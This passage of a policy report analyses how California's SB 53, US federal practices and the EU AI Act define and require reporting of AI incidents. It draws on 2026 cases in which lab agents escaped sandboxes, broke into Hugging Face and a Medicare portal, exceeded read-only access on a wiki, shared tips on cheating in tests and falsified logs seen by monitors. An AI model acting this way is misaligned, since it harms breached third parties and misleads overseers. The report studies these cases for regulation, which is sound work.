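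To separate the two explanations, laboratories would have to publish how many comparable runs they made each month as well as how many incidents they found. If a laboratory finds two incidents among 10,000 runs in January and six among 60,000 in July, its incident count triples while its rate per run halves. The number of laboratories reporting incidents is also weak evidence of a general problem. In early August, Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, cautioned that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. Meta's and Google's cases doubled the number of companies involved, but both came from the contractor already implicated in Anthropic's, so they add less evidence than two independent cases would.

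Companies also decide what counts as an incident. OpenAI's agents took over a wiki and used it to share tips on cheating in tests, which OpenAI treated as misalignment, meaning a failure to follow human intentions. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI had historically classified such behaviour as a research issue rather than a security issue. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI also argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents. If a company moves cases from research to security, its number of reported incidents rises even if its models' behaviour has not changed.

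Public databases add further distortions. The OECD's news monitor has two entries for the Meta case. *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) treats the altered systems as harm, while *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) states that no damage occurred but still classifies the event as an incident. Four days later, the monitor added *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), which correctly grouped the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cases under Irregular, but the monitor recorded this grouping as another event.

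### When to tell the people affected

Anthropic notified the three organisations three days after it found the break-ins, with a weekend in between. OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August and emailed the agency responsible, Services Australia, 29 days later. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from the breach itself, using the American date for the breach and the Australian date for the email. Using either country's dates for both events gives 83 days.

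Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. This reasoning has some merit, because a search through billions of runs will produce many false leads, and each mistaken warning takes up the time of some organisation's security staff. Early accounts can also be wrong, as Anthropic's was about why Claude had attacked.

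But Anthropic's correction was not about whose systems Claude had entered, which was what the three organisations most needed to know. OpenAI also couldn't finish checking the facts alone, because Services Australia had the portal's logs. Services Australia staff used them to test OpenAI's claim about what the agent had done. Meanwhile, the flaw the agent had used stayed open. Services Australia took the portal offline on 15 September, 34 days after OpenAI documented the breach.

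Australian ministers objected to both the delay and the method of OpenAI's notice. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that Anthony Albanese also called the manner of the notice unacceptable, because OpenAI had written to an agency's public mailbox for security tips. Staff checked that mailbox once a day and saw the email about 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September. When a minister's adviser asked whether the agency had involved Australia's AI Safety Institute, its security chief answered that the agency had first worked on verifying and mitigating the flaw. OpenAI had given a similar reason for waiting, although its delay was much longer.

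Public disclosure is a separate decision, and caution is easier to defend here because a public report about an unrepaired flaw can help attackers. Services Australia's security chief wanted OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without the agency's consent. Google argued instead that its case needed no announcement because Gemini had stopped and caused no harm. It says it made sure the three companies knew. But other laboratories can't search for a pattern they haven't heard of, and Anthropic had begun its own search only because OpenAI published.

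Kwon conceded that OpenAI should have told the affected parties much sooner, even with partial information. He also agreed that the Medicare breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome such a requirement.

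## What California and US agencies count as an incident

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California already had a mandatory reporting law for AI incidents, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. OpenAI is based in San Francisco, but state officials concluded that it did not have to report the break-in. Under SB 53, most kinds of event count as incidents only after someone has died or been injured.

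### The four kinds of critical safety incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report every "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). There are four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or their modification or theft, if it results in death or bodily injury
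- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model, if it causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack, or in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

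This list leaves out ordinary malfunctions, even deadly ones. Suppose a hosted model dropped the last lines of clinic letters, as in the hypothetical week in June, and 60 patients died because their doctors never saw the diagnosis. The model would not have helped with a weapon, committed a crime or evaded anyone's control. Lawyers could still argue over whether this was a "loss of control", which the Act does not define, but shortening a letter is far from the term's usual meaning.

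A case could also depend on the meaning of "single incident", which the Act does not define either. If copies of one unsupervised agent stole $400,000 from each of 3,000 companies, the total would be $1.2 billion. That is over the limit if the thefts count as one incident, but each theft alone is far below it. Irregular and its critics had much the same argument about break-ins with a shared cause.

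Summaries of SB 53 differ on whether property damage can make a theft of model weights reportable, probably because the Act contains two definitions of a critical safety incident. The reporting duty uses the narrower definition. The broader one, in the Labor Code, helps determine which employees have whistleblower protection. It adds property damage to the clause on weights and covers a wider class of models. FindLaw reproduces the Labor Code definition.

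### The two deadlines

A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it. The report gives the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer can amend the report later, so it can file before it fully understands the incident.

But a developer may discover an event before it qualifies as a critical safety incident. A developer that finds in March that someone has stolen its model weights has nothing to report until the theft leads to an injury. If the injury occurs in September, in another company's systems, the developer can't know that a report is due until someone links the injury to the theft.

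If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Read literally, this rule leaves a gap because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. Suppose a model escaped its developer's control and was about to switch off a hospital's ventilators. The escape would not count as a reportable loss of control until it had injured someone, so the 24-hour period would start too late, unless the model had also deceived its developer in the way the Act describes.

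### The Hugging Face break-in under SB 53

Mission Local (2026) reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a state hearing on 10 August 2026 that the break-in "did not meet the threshold". This was testimony, not a formal ruling, and the article quotes no reasoning for it.

Most of the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. The agents took code, credentials and datasets from Hugging Face, but there is no report that they reached a frontier model's weights. They carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded OpenAI's control, two of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk. But nobody died, and rebuilding some servers and replacing credentials costs far less than $1 billion. OpenAI also lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense, but this did not count because it caused no death or bodily injury.

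Deception of the developer is harder to rule out because it is the only kind of incident that requires no injury or damage. The Act covers deceptive techniques used "to subvert" monitoring, which describes a purpose rather than a result. The false log entries that METR and Redwood Research found might therefore qualify even if, as OpenAI claims, none affected its monitors. Snow could hardly have considered the METR finding, because the review came out 16 days after he spoke.

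SB 53's exception for evaluations covers only a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls, in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". News reports have mostly pointed to this exception, but two describe it too broadly. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local describes the reporting duty as limited to events outside an evaluation.

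The exception makes sense for tests designed to elicit misbehavior. A laboratory may, for example, give a model a fake opportunity to disable its monitoring to see whether the model takes it. If laboratories had to report every such test in which the model misbehaved, Cal OES would receive many reports of planned events, and laboratories would have a reason to test less. This reasoning does not apply to a model that falsifies its log during a mathematics test, because nobody designed the test to elicit falsification.

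ExploitGym falls between these examples. OpenAI designed its test to elicit attacks on software, but the tasks did not require agents to deceive OpenAI, so the exception probably does not apply. Agents had also started misusing the shared server during training in May, outside any evaluation. OpenAI could argue that a test of unrestricted hacking invites every kind of trickery, including tampering with logs. But reading the exception that broadly would defeat much of the clause's purpose, since nearly all the break-ins that came to light in 2026 happened during tests.

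The final condition is a better reason for Snow's conclusion. The deception must occur "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". This condition concerns the deception, not the attack by about 700 agents on another company, even if the attack arguably demonstrated such a risk. A few false log entries with no known effect are weak evidence about the chance of 50 deaths. The Act also provides no baseline for the increase, so a developer that had already rated its model's risk as high could claim that a new deception added little.

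Snow's conclusion is therefore defensible, though another official could reasonably have disagreed. Even if OpenAI had treated its 27 June discoveries as a critical safety incident, a report might not have prevented the break-in. The 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face's systems.

### Shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 both take effect at the beginning of 2027 and give developers 72 hours to report an incident, less time than California allows. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, describe the two laws' definitions as essentially the same as California's. They judge that no AI breakout so far has clearly met California's definition, so the shorter deadline would have made no difference to those cases.

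The reporting deadline could make a large difference under a wider definition of an incident. OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August. Counting from that date, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 15 August, 26 days before OpenAI emailed Services Australia, and a 15-day deadline would have expired on 27 August, 14 days before the email.

Even then, the report would have gone to a state office, not to the agency with the vulnerable portal. California's provisions, which Counsel Stack reproduces in full, let Cal OES and the Attorney General pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Confidentiality may make developers more candid, but another laboratory could not use a report to start a look-back search unless an official or the developer shared it.

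### The federal "control incident"

Fischer and Presta say no federal law clearly requires companies to report such breakouts. On 16 October 2026, three federal bodies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while training or evaluating AI agents. The bodies were NIST, the national standards institute; the NSA, an intelligence agency; and CISA, which works to protect civilian networks and infrastructure. The practices call AI "super intelligence", or SI, a term that an executive order requires in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

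The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) sets out the new definitions. An "SI control incident" occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These measures, whether explicit or implicit, must serve to define the agents' task or ensure human oversight. A "near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

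Neither definition requires harm. The agencies distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system is the target. One event can be both. Their examples of control incidents include unauthorised payments, unauthorised messages to outsiders and unauthorised control of physical equipment.

The table applies California's law and the federal practices to events from earlier sections and to two hypothetical events. The classifications are interpretations, except for the state's view of the break-in.

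| Event | SB 53 | Federal practices |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents reach the internet through the package server, May 2026 | Probably no report | Control incident |
| One agent leaves one note on that server | No report | Possibly a near miss |
| Agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026 | No report, according to Cal OES | Control incident |
| An OpenAI agent opens non-public files on the Medicare portal | Probably no report | Control incident |
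| An agent deletes a customer's files because an attacker hid instructions in a web page | No report without an injury or a catastrophe | Not a control incident |
| A model shortens clinic letters and 60 patients die | Probably no report | Not a control incident |

The federal definition would have covered what OpenAI discovered in late May, about six weeks before the break-in. It also fits the British tests, where agents had no explicit rules about using the internet, because an operator's limits can be implicit.

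The word "uninstructed" is harder to apply. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 was given a fictional company to attack and attacked a real one with the same name. Its actions after it recognised that the company was real seem better described as uninstructed, though one could say that the attack followed its instructions. The agencies' examples also include exploiting a weakness introduced by human error, so a contractor's mistake does not exempt the agent's actions.

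The agencies count an action as instructed if either the operator or an adversary directed it. Control incidents therefore exclude prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, and cases where someone deliberately built a back door into the model. The distinction helps investigators who already know the cause, because an attacker and a misbehaving agent call for different remedies, but it is much less useful at the start of an investigation. When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it did not know who was behind the agents, so it could not have determined whether the break-in was a control incident.

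TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* raises a related objection, that the practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents. Its author, an executive at the security company Mitiga, says about half of the roughly 30 cases that four laboratories disclosed between July and October reached an outside party. He wants companies to keep their own records of what agents do in their systems, beyond the agents' reach. Mitiga has a commercial interest in this advice, but the Medicare case supports the advice, since Services Australia used the portal's logs to check OpenAI's account.

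Unlike SB 53, the practices call for operators to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including third parties that were not the final target. Operators should also share timelines and transcripts with the people responding and, after meeting any legal duties, share control incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies also want details made public as early as feasible, where appropriate.

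### Chains of insignificant actions

The federal definition leaves unclear whether a chain of actions counts as an incident when no single action in it is significant. Each of the first notes on OpenAI's message board was trivial, but a later, similar board helped hundreds of agents attack a company.

The definition could cover such a chain, because it refers to "actions" in the plural and to "one or more" agents. An operator could therefore decide that the notes were significant together. But the definition doesn't require operators to consider them together, and staff who assess each alert separately would find no incident. The near-miss category is more promising, since a single note could present a foreseeable risk of something worse, but someone at OpenAI would have had to foresee that risk in May.

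Another recommended practice is for operators to investigate whether similar agents were involved or had parallel control failures. This could have helped OpenAI connect the observations from May and June. But the practice is meant for responding to an incident, so staff must recognise one part of a chain before they look for the rest.

Chains that cross company boundaries are harder still. In the cascade version of the invented week, the insurer's assistant correctly returned claims that lacked diagnosis codes, and the pharmacy's software correctly waited for approval. No agent exceeded its task, so none of the three organisations had a control incident. Waymo's cars also followed company policy during the blackout, so that was not a control incident either.

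### Why California set the threshold high

An earlier version of SB 53 had a lower threshold for critical safety incidents. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the amendments that legislators made to address opposition. One required actual harm for certain categories of critical safety incident. Others removed a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Several business groups still opposed the bill or wanted more changes, while Anthropic supported it.

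Legal certainty is a serious argument for requiring harm. A company facing a $1 million penalty needs to know when a duty applies, and it can usually agree with a regulator on whether someone was hurt. Under the deception clause, which doesn't require harm, lawyers could disagree about the purpose of the false entries, the design of the test and the size of the risk, even with the facts of the break-in public.

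A high threshold also limits false reports and paperwork. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 is "not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* warns that if only the largest laboratories can meet a reporting standard, smaller research teams will be less able to find and share dangerous failures. It proposes common templates and narrow rules.

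The number of reports about actual breaches would probably be manageable. If OpenAI had filed one report for each of the more than 100 organisations it has notified, Cal OES would have received about two a week from the company since November 2025, the earliest month its review covers. There could be far more near misses, especially if every blocked attempt counted, so a rule that included them would need some test of seriousness.

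### The case for near misses and internal tests

A duty that begins with an injury cannot give much warning of the first one. It also leaves officials dependent on companies' goodwill. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of 18 September 2026, observes that the public learned of the recent incidents only from independent research, from developers and breached companies, and from government evaluators. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, makes seven recommendations to lawmakers:

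1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to attribute agents' actions.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Encourage early and candid reports by piloting "safe harbor" arrangements, which give companies that report some legal protection.
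7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they make them, and ensure that the industry shares the lessons.

Including near misses in the definition would change the most. SB 53 already covers models that a company uses only internally, as the question about internal use on its report form indicates. The break-in fell outside the law mainly because no one was injured, so adding training and evaluation to the law without changing the harm conditions would achieve little.

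Several of the other proposals address specific problems from July. With better attribution, Hugging Face might have known whose agents were in its systems before OpenAI made contact on 20 July. A duty to preserve data might have saved the first message board, which OpenAI erased when it rebuilt the server. METR and Redwood Research did not examine what OpenAI's staff knew in May, but an independent investigation with a wider remit could have. The safe harbour has a more obvious drawback, because the state would give up some of its power to punish the companies that report. None of the seven proposals is an aggregation rule, so a series of events that each fell short of a near miss would still go unreported.

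OpenAI's leaders have also publicly called for SB 53 to go further since the break-in, Mission Local reports. They had opposed SB 1047, an earlier California bill with mandatory audits and a shutdown requirement, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. OpenAI's change of position weakens the claim that a broader duty would be unworkable for developers, but general support commits a company to little until legislators propose an actual definition.

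### Changes under way by December 2026

Newsom's office answered criticism of SB 53 by saying the law was designed to be updated as threats evolve. The committee's analysis describes an annual review by the state's Department of Technology, starting by 1 January 2027, of the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". That review could change which companies must report, but not which incidents they must report. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still described California's definition of a critical safety incident as narrow.

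SB 53 also lets Cal OES accept compliance with a federal law or guidance document in place of its own reporting rules, if the federal reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer that chose this route would violate state law if it failed to meet the federal standards, so even voluntary guidance could become binding on it. The October practices probably wouldn't qualify, because they invite information sharing, whereas SB 53 requires a report within 15 days.

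A Senate bill would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA, a minor outlet. A duty this narrow would miss many of the cases here. NIST's plans are broader but remain guidance. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency intends to revise its main guide to incident response and may add a part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that could cause harm. That part could include the shortened clinic letters, which neither SB 53 nor the October practices seem to cover.

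## What the EU AI Act counts as a serious incident

If software that shortened clinic letters led to 60 deaths, Californian law would probably not require a report. Under the European Union's AI Act, even one such death would be a serious incident, although the software had not helped an attacker or escaped anyone's control. However, the Act would require a report only if the software belonged to one of two regulated groups and its provider, the company that puts it on the market, had reason to link the software to the deaths.

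### Four kinds of harm

Under Article 3(49) of the Act, which Sidhu and colleagues quote in full, an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" is serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of the following:

- a death, or serious damage to someone's health
- a disruption of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
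- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition covers cascades because it includes the words "or indirectly". If a patient had died without her medicine in the invented week, the hospital's software could have led to her death through two other organisations. The definition covers an "incident" as well as a malfunction, so the system doesn't have to malfunction, but near misses do not count.

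The Act's thresholds are uneven. As under the OECD's wording, a disruption of infrastructure must be irreversible, which would exclude Cloudflare's outage. The Act's wording doesn't require a breach of fundamental rights obligations to be serious. Read literally, the definition could cover a hiring system that rejected one applicant because of her sex, but not a day-long power cut that hurt nobody.

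The law firm DLA Piper (2025) says the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague, and that industry has criticised the resulting confusion. The European Commission published draft guidance in autumn 2025 to clarify the terms. According to the law firm Hunton, the draft's examples of an incident or malfunction include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour. Anthropic's weeks of degraded answers would fit that list, but would count as a serious incident only if they had also caused one of the four harms. The draft's factors for assessing property damage include how significant the property is and how permanent the damage is (Taylor Wessing, 2025). A few hours lost to corrupted code would probably not qualify.

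### Two duties to report

*Article 73* of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to a national market surveillance authority, the kind of body that also checks whether products are safe. High-risk systems are those for sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as the safety of critical infrastructure.

Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk". Their providers must track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the Commission's AI Office. Reports are due "without undue delay", which sets no fixed period. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can follow voluntarily to demonstrate compliance, sets deadlines in days. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the deadlines for general-purpose models, and Sidhu and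 colleagues list those in Article 73.

| Event | High-risk systems (Article 73) | General-purpose models (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights | No separate period | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days | 15 days |
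| Updates | A complete report after an incomplete one | Every 4 weeks until the incident is resolved, then a final report within 60 days |

The most important difference is in the cybersecurity row. Article 3(49) doesn't mention cybersecurity, so under Article 73 a break-in counts as a serious incident only if it leads to one of the four harms.

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. Meta has not signed. It still has to report serious incidents under Article 55, but it has not promised to do so within five days of a cyberattack.

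Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force. According to The National Law Review, it moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Article 73 is in a different chapter of the Act from most of those duties, so a lawyer could argue that it still applies from the original date. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems and will probably have little effect until the other rules for those systems apply, so for now the duty on general-purpose models is the relevant one.

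### Why a cascade may never start the deadline

Under Article 73, a provider's reporting deadline starts once the provider knows of a potentially serious incident and has either established a causal link to its AI system or sees a reasonable likelihood of one. This works well for a single faulty product, such as a medical device that gives a patient the wrong dose, because the maker will suspect the device at once.

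A cascade is different. Suppose that in the cascade version of the invented week all three products count as high-risk, and a patient whose prescription is delayed dies on 8 June:

1. The pharmacy's supplier hears about the death and checks its software. The software waited for the insurer's approval, as it should, so the supplier sees no causal link and files no report.
2. The insurer's assistant returned a claim that had no diagnosis code, which was also correct. Its supplier has probably never heard of the patient.
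3. The hospital's dictation software dropped the code. The hospital recorded a formatting fault and closed the ticket days earlier, so the supplier of that software doesn't know that anyone died.
4. No supplier both knows about the death and suspects its own product. No deadline starts, and no supplier has broken the rule.

The order of the duties makes this harder to fix. According to Taylor Wessing, a provider must investigate thoroughly, assess the risk and take corrective action after it has reported. But the duty to report depends on a suspected link between the AI system and the incident, and finding a link usually takes an investigation. Article 73 does not require a provider that suspects no link to look for one.

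"Reasonable likelihood" is a lower standard than proof, but each provider applies it to its own system, so the test becomes weaker as more systems are involved. Suppose investigators know that one of five AI systems caused a death, but not which one. Each provider can put the chance that its system was responsible at 20%. If a reasonable likelihood means at least 30% (the Act gives no figure), none of them has to report, even though an AI system certainly caused the death. If there were only two possible systems, the chance for each would be 50%, and both providers would have to report.

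Article 73 also allows a provider to file an incomplete first report and complete it later, so missing details are no reason to delay. If the hospital's supplier learned of the death on 10 June and thought its missing text was a likely cause, it could file a report by 20 June that contained little more than the date and its suspicion. But this option helps only a provider that already suspects its own system, and it doesn't link separate reports. If the hospital and the pharmacy were in different countries, two national authorities could each receive an incomplete report and not connect the two.

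### One system and one occurrence

In January, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) criticised the draft guidance on similar grounds in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*. They argue that its drafters assumed a single AI system would cause each incident in a single occurrence, whereas some of the most serious risks come from interacting systems or from many small events that add up. They want the guidelines to recognise both. Guidelines that counted cumulative harm would contain an aggregation rule, which neither California's law nor the federal practices have.

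The main example is the German fuel market, where filling stations' pricing algorithms began reacting to each other and prices rose without any explicit agreement. Invented prices can illustrate how this happens. Suppose two neighbouring stations both charge €1.75 a litre. If one cut its price to €1.70, it would normally win customers from the other. But if the other station's algorithm matches the cut within minutes, the first station gains no customers and earns less on every litre. Each algorithm learns not to cut its price, and drivers keep paying €1.75.

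The example supports the critics' general point. Neither algorithm has malfunctioned, and neither could keep the price high alone, because drivers would go to the other station. The harm is a price that stays too high rather than a single occurrence. But the Act's causal test fits the example better than the critics suggest. Replacing either algorithm with one that competed normally would bring the price down, so each has indirectly led to the harm, and Article 3(49) does not require a sole cause. However, neither provider could establish this causal link from its own records, where the other station looks like an ordinary expensive competitor.

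The fuel market would fall outside Article 73 even if the Commission adopted every change the critics want, because fuel pricing is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The harm is also hard to fit into the definition. A driver who buys 40 litres at 5 cents too much per litre loses €2. Over 100,000 purchases that comes to €200,000, but no individual suffers serious harm to property. The overcharging is a standing condition, like the Dutch benefits scandal. Guidelines can only interpret the Act, so legislators would have to amend it to cover this. A competition authority seems better placed to find overcharging like this, because it can compare prices across the whole market.

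Fernández Ashman and colleagues give other examples that test the guidance more fairly. In one, someone feeds false data into networked AI systems that control a power grid, causing a series of power cuts. Critical infrastructure is a high-risk area, the harm could be serious, and each operator might see only a local fault. A sentence in the guidelines about interacting systems could help here, because it would give a provider whose own product worked correctly a reason to consider the other systems involved. Article 72 of the Act already requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale, including, where relevant, their interaction with other AI systems.

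Another of their examples is a cyberattack that a state-linked group divided into innocuous-looking tasks for Claude. Because Claude is a general-purpose model, Article 55 is the more natural route for reporting the attack, and better Article 73 guidelines would help little.

The critics also complained that the draft gave outsiders no structured way to report. The Commission has since provided part of an answer. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes three channels open by August:

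- A complaints tool is open to anyone who gives their identity, but it excludes complaints about the obligations on general-purpose models.
- A whistleblower tool accepts anonymous reports about those models, but only from people with a professional connection to the provider.
- Companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about the model's provider.

None of these suits an outside researcher who notices a general-purpose model misbehaving, or a company that such a model has broken into.

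The critics still seem to be waiting for an answer on interaction and cumulative harm. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, expected the final guidelines to apply from 2 August 2026, but there is no sign of a final version as of the end of November. Postponing the high-risk rules has made the guidelines much less urgent and gives the Commission time to deal with the objections.

### Whether OpenAI had to report the break-in

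OpenAI told the Commission about the Hugging Face break-in before announcing it on 21 July 2026, according to officials cited in The Indian Express article *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The two companies had made the link only on 20 July, so the Commission heard within about a day. It is unclear whether OpenAI's notice was a formal report under Article 55.

The Code's five-day period would have ended on 25 July if it ran from the link. If it ran from the break-in, it would have ended on 16 July, four days before anyone at OpenAI knew there was something to report. OpenAI could only have met the first deadline, and by that standard it was quick. Starting the period earlier would not have produced an earlier report, because the delay came from detection.

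OpenAI may not have had to report the attack at all. Nobody died, and Hugging Face restored its systems. An AI hosting company is not obviously critical infrastructure, and having to replace servers and credentials is a modest property loss. The clause on fundamental rights might have applied if the agents had exposed Europeans' personal data, but there is no report that they did. Fischer and Presta therefore consider it arguable that the definition does not cover the attack. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the attack was reportable but warn that future incidents may not be.

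The Commission takes the wider view, counting cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents in its guidelines on general-purpose models. The guidelines are not binding, so a court could decide that the Commission had stretched the definition. OpenAI would have difficulty arguing this because it signed a code with a reporting deadline for such breaches. Meta, which also had a break-in but did not sign the code, could argue it more easily.

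OpenAI notified the Commission in July, so the dispute matters more for events it may not have reported. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, covers two such events from May. In one, agents targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. The independent security researchers who made the case public said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI answered that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the company had filed no formal report about RubyGems.

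The other event was the takeover of a wiki belonging to German software developers. The agents had permission only to read the site, but they posted about 18,000 messages. Press reports conflict on whether OpenAI reported this case. In the Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirms that an incident report had arrived, while Euractiv states that OpenAI did not report the wiki takeover. Regnier may have meant the Hugging Face report. Euractiv plausibly infers that OpenAI reads the duty to report "serious incidents" fairly narrowly.

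Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, accepts that a report on the wiki existed but finds it hard to say which of the four harms would have required one. He points to a sentence in the Code under which reporting "is not an admission of wrongdoing", which makes it less risky for a company to report a doubtful case. His firm sells training in AI compliance, so it benefits when customers take such details seriously.

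Hennis also draws attention to near misses, which the Code mentions three times and the Act does not mention. Signatories must consider them when identifying risks, and must reassess their whole safety framework if serious incidents or near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable. EU rules come no closer than this to combining weak signals. In May alone, OpenAI's agents set up a message board on the company's own server, filled a wiki with messages and did something disputed at RubyGems. If OpenAI had treated these as three near misses of the same kind, the Code could have required a reassessment before July. However, the company decides what a near miss suggests, and it has to know about the events first. The monitoring methods listed in the Code include watching public forums and software repositories, which are the kinds of places where the agents appeared.

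### Models that are still in testing

The duty might not apply to the Hugging Face attack at all, because the AI Act mostly regulates products and ties its duties to placing them on the market. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of an internal test, and most of them ran on an unreleased research model. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that there is no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models.

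The Commission has given two answers to this objection that do not quite match. It told Soares that obligations apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement", which would include every internal test. But an official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing unless a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as the official believes happened with Hugging Face. Under the narrower view, the message board that OpenAI's staff saw in May would not have concerned the AI Office, because it was on OpenAI's own server. The Office could act only after agents had reached outside systems, which would be too late for an early warning.

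The narrower view also makes the duty depend on where the damage occurs. Australia's Medicare portal is outside the EU market, so OpenAI's breach of it would probably not count. Europeans use Hugging Face's services, but it is an American company and the agents reached very little customer content, so a lawyer for OpenAI could question how much this affected the EU market.

Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, argue that current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports their warning and the Commission's denial. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* notes that the Act's exemption for testing does not cover tests under real-world conditions, which may support the Commission's position. If an agent attacks a real company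 during a laboratory test, the test has arguably become a real-world one, even though nobody planned it.

### The AI Office's investigation

The duties on providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could investigate and fine providers only from 2 August 2026, three weeks after the break-in. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Some requests concerned model security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. The Commission did not name the recipients.

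On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Hardwareluxx's summary, the Commission found the companies' voluntary accounts insufficient and wanted much more information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, had called a meeting of the Office's scientific panel on 9 October, and Punto Informatico reports that the requests for information followed the panel's advice. These requests covered the same subjects as those made in August, so some may not have been new.

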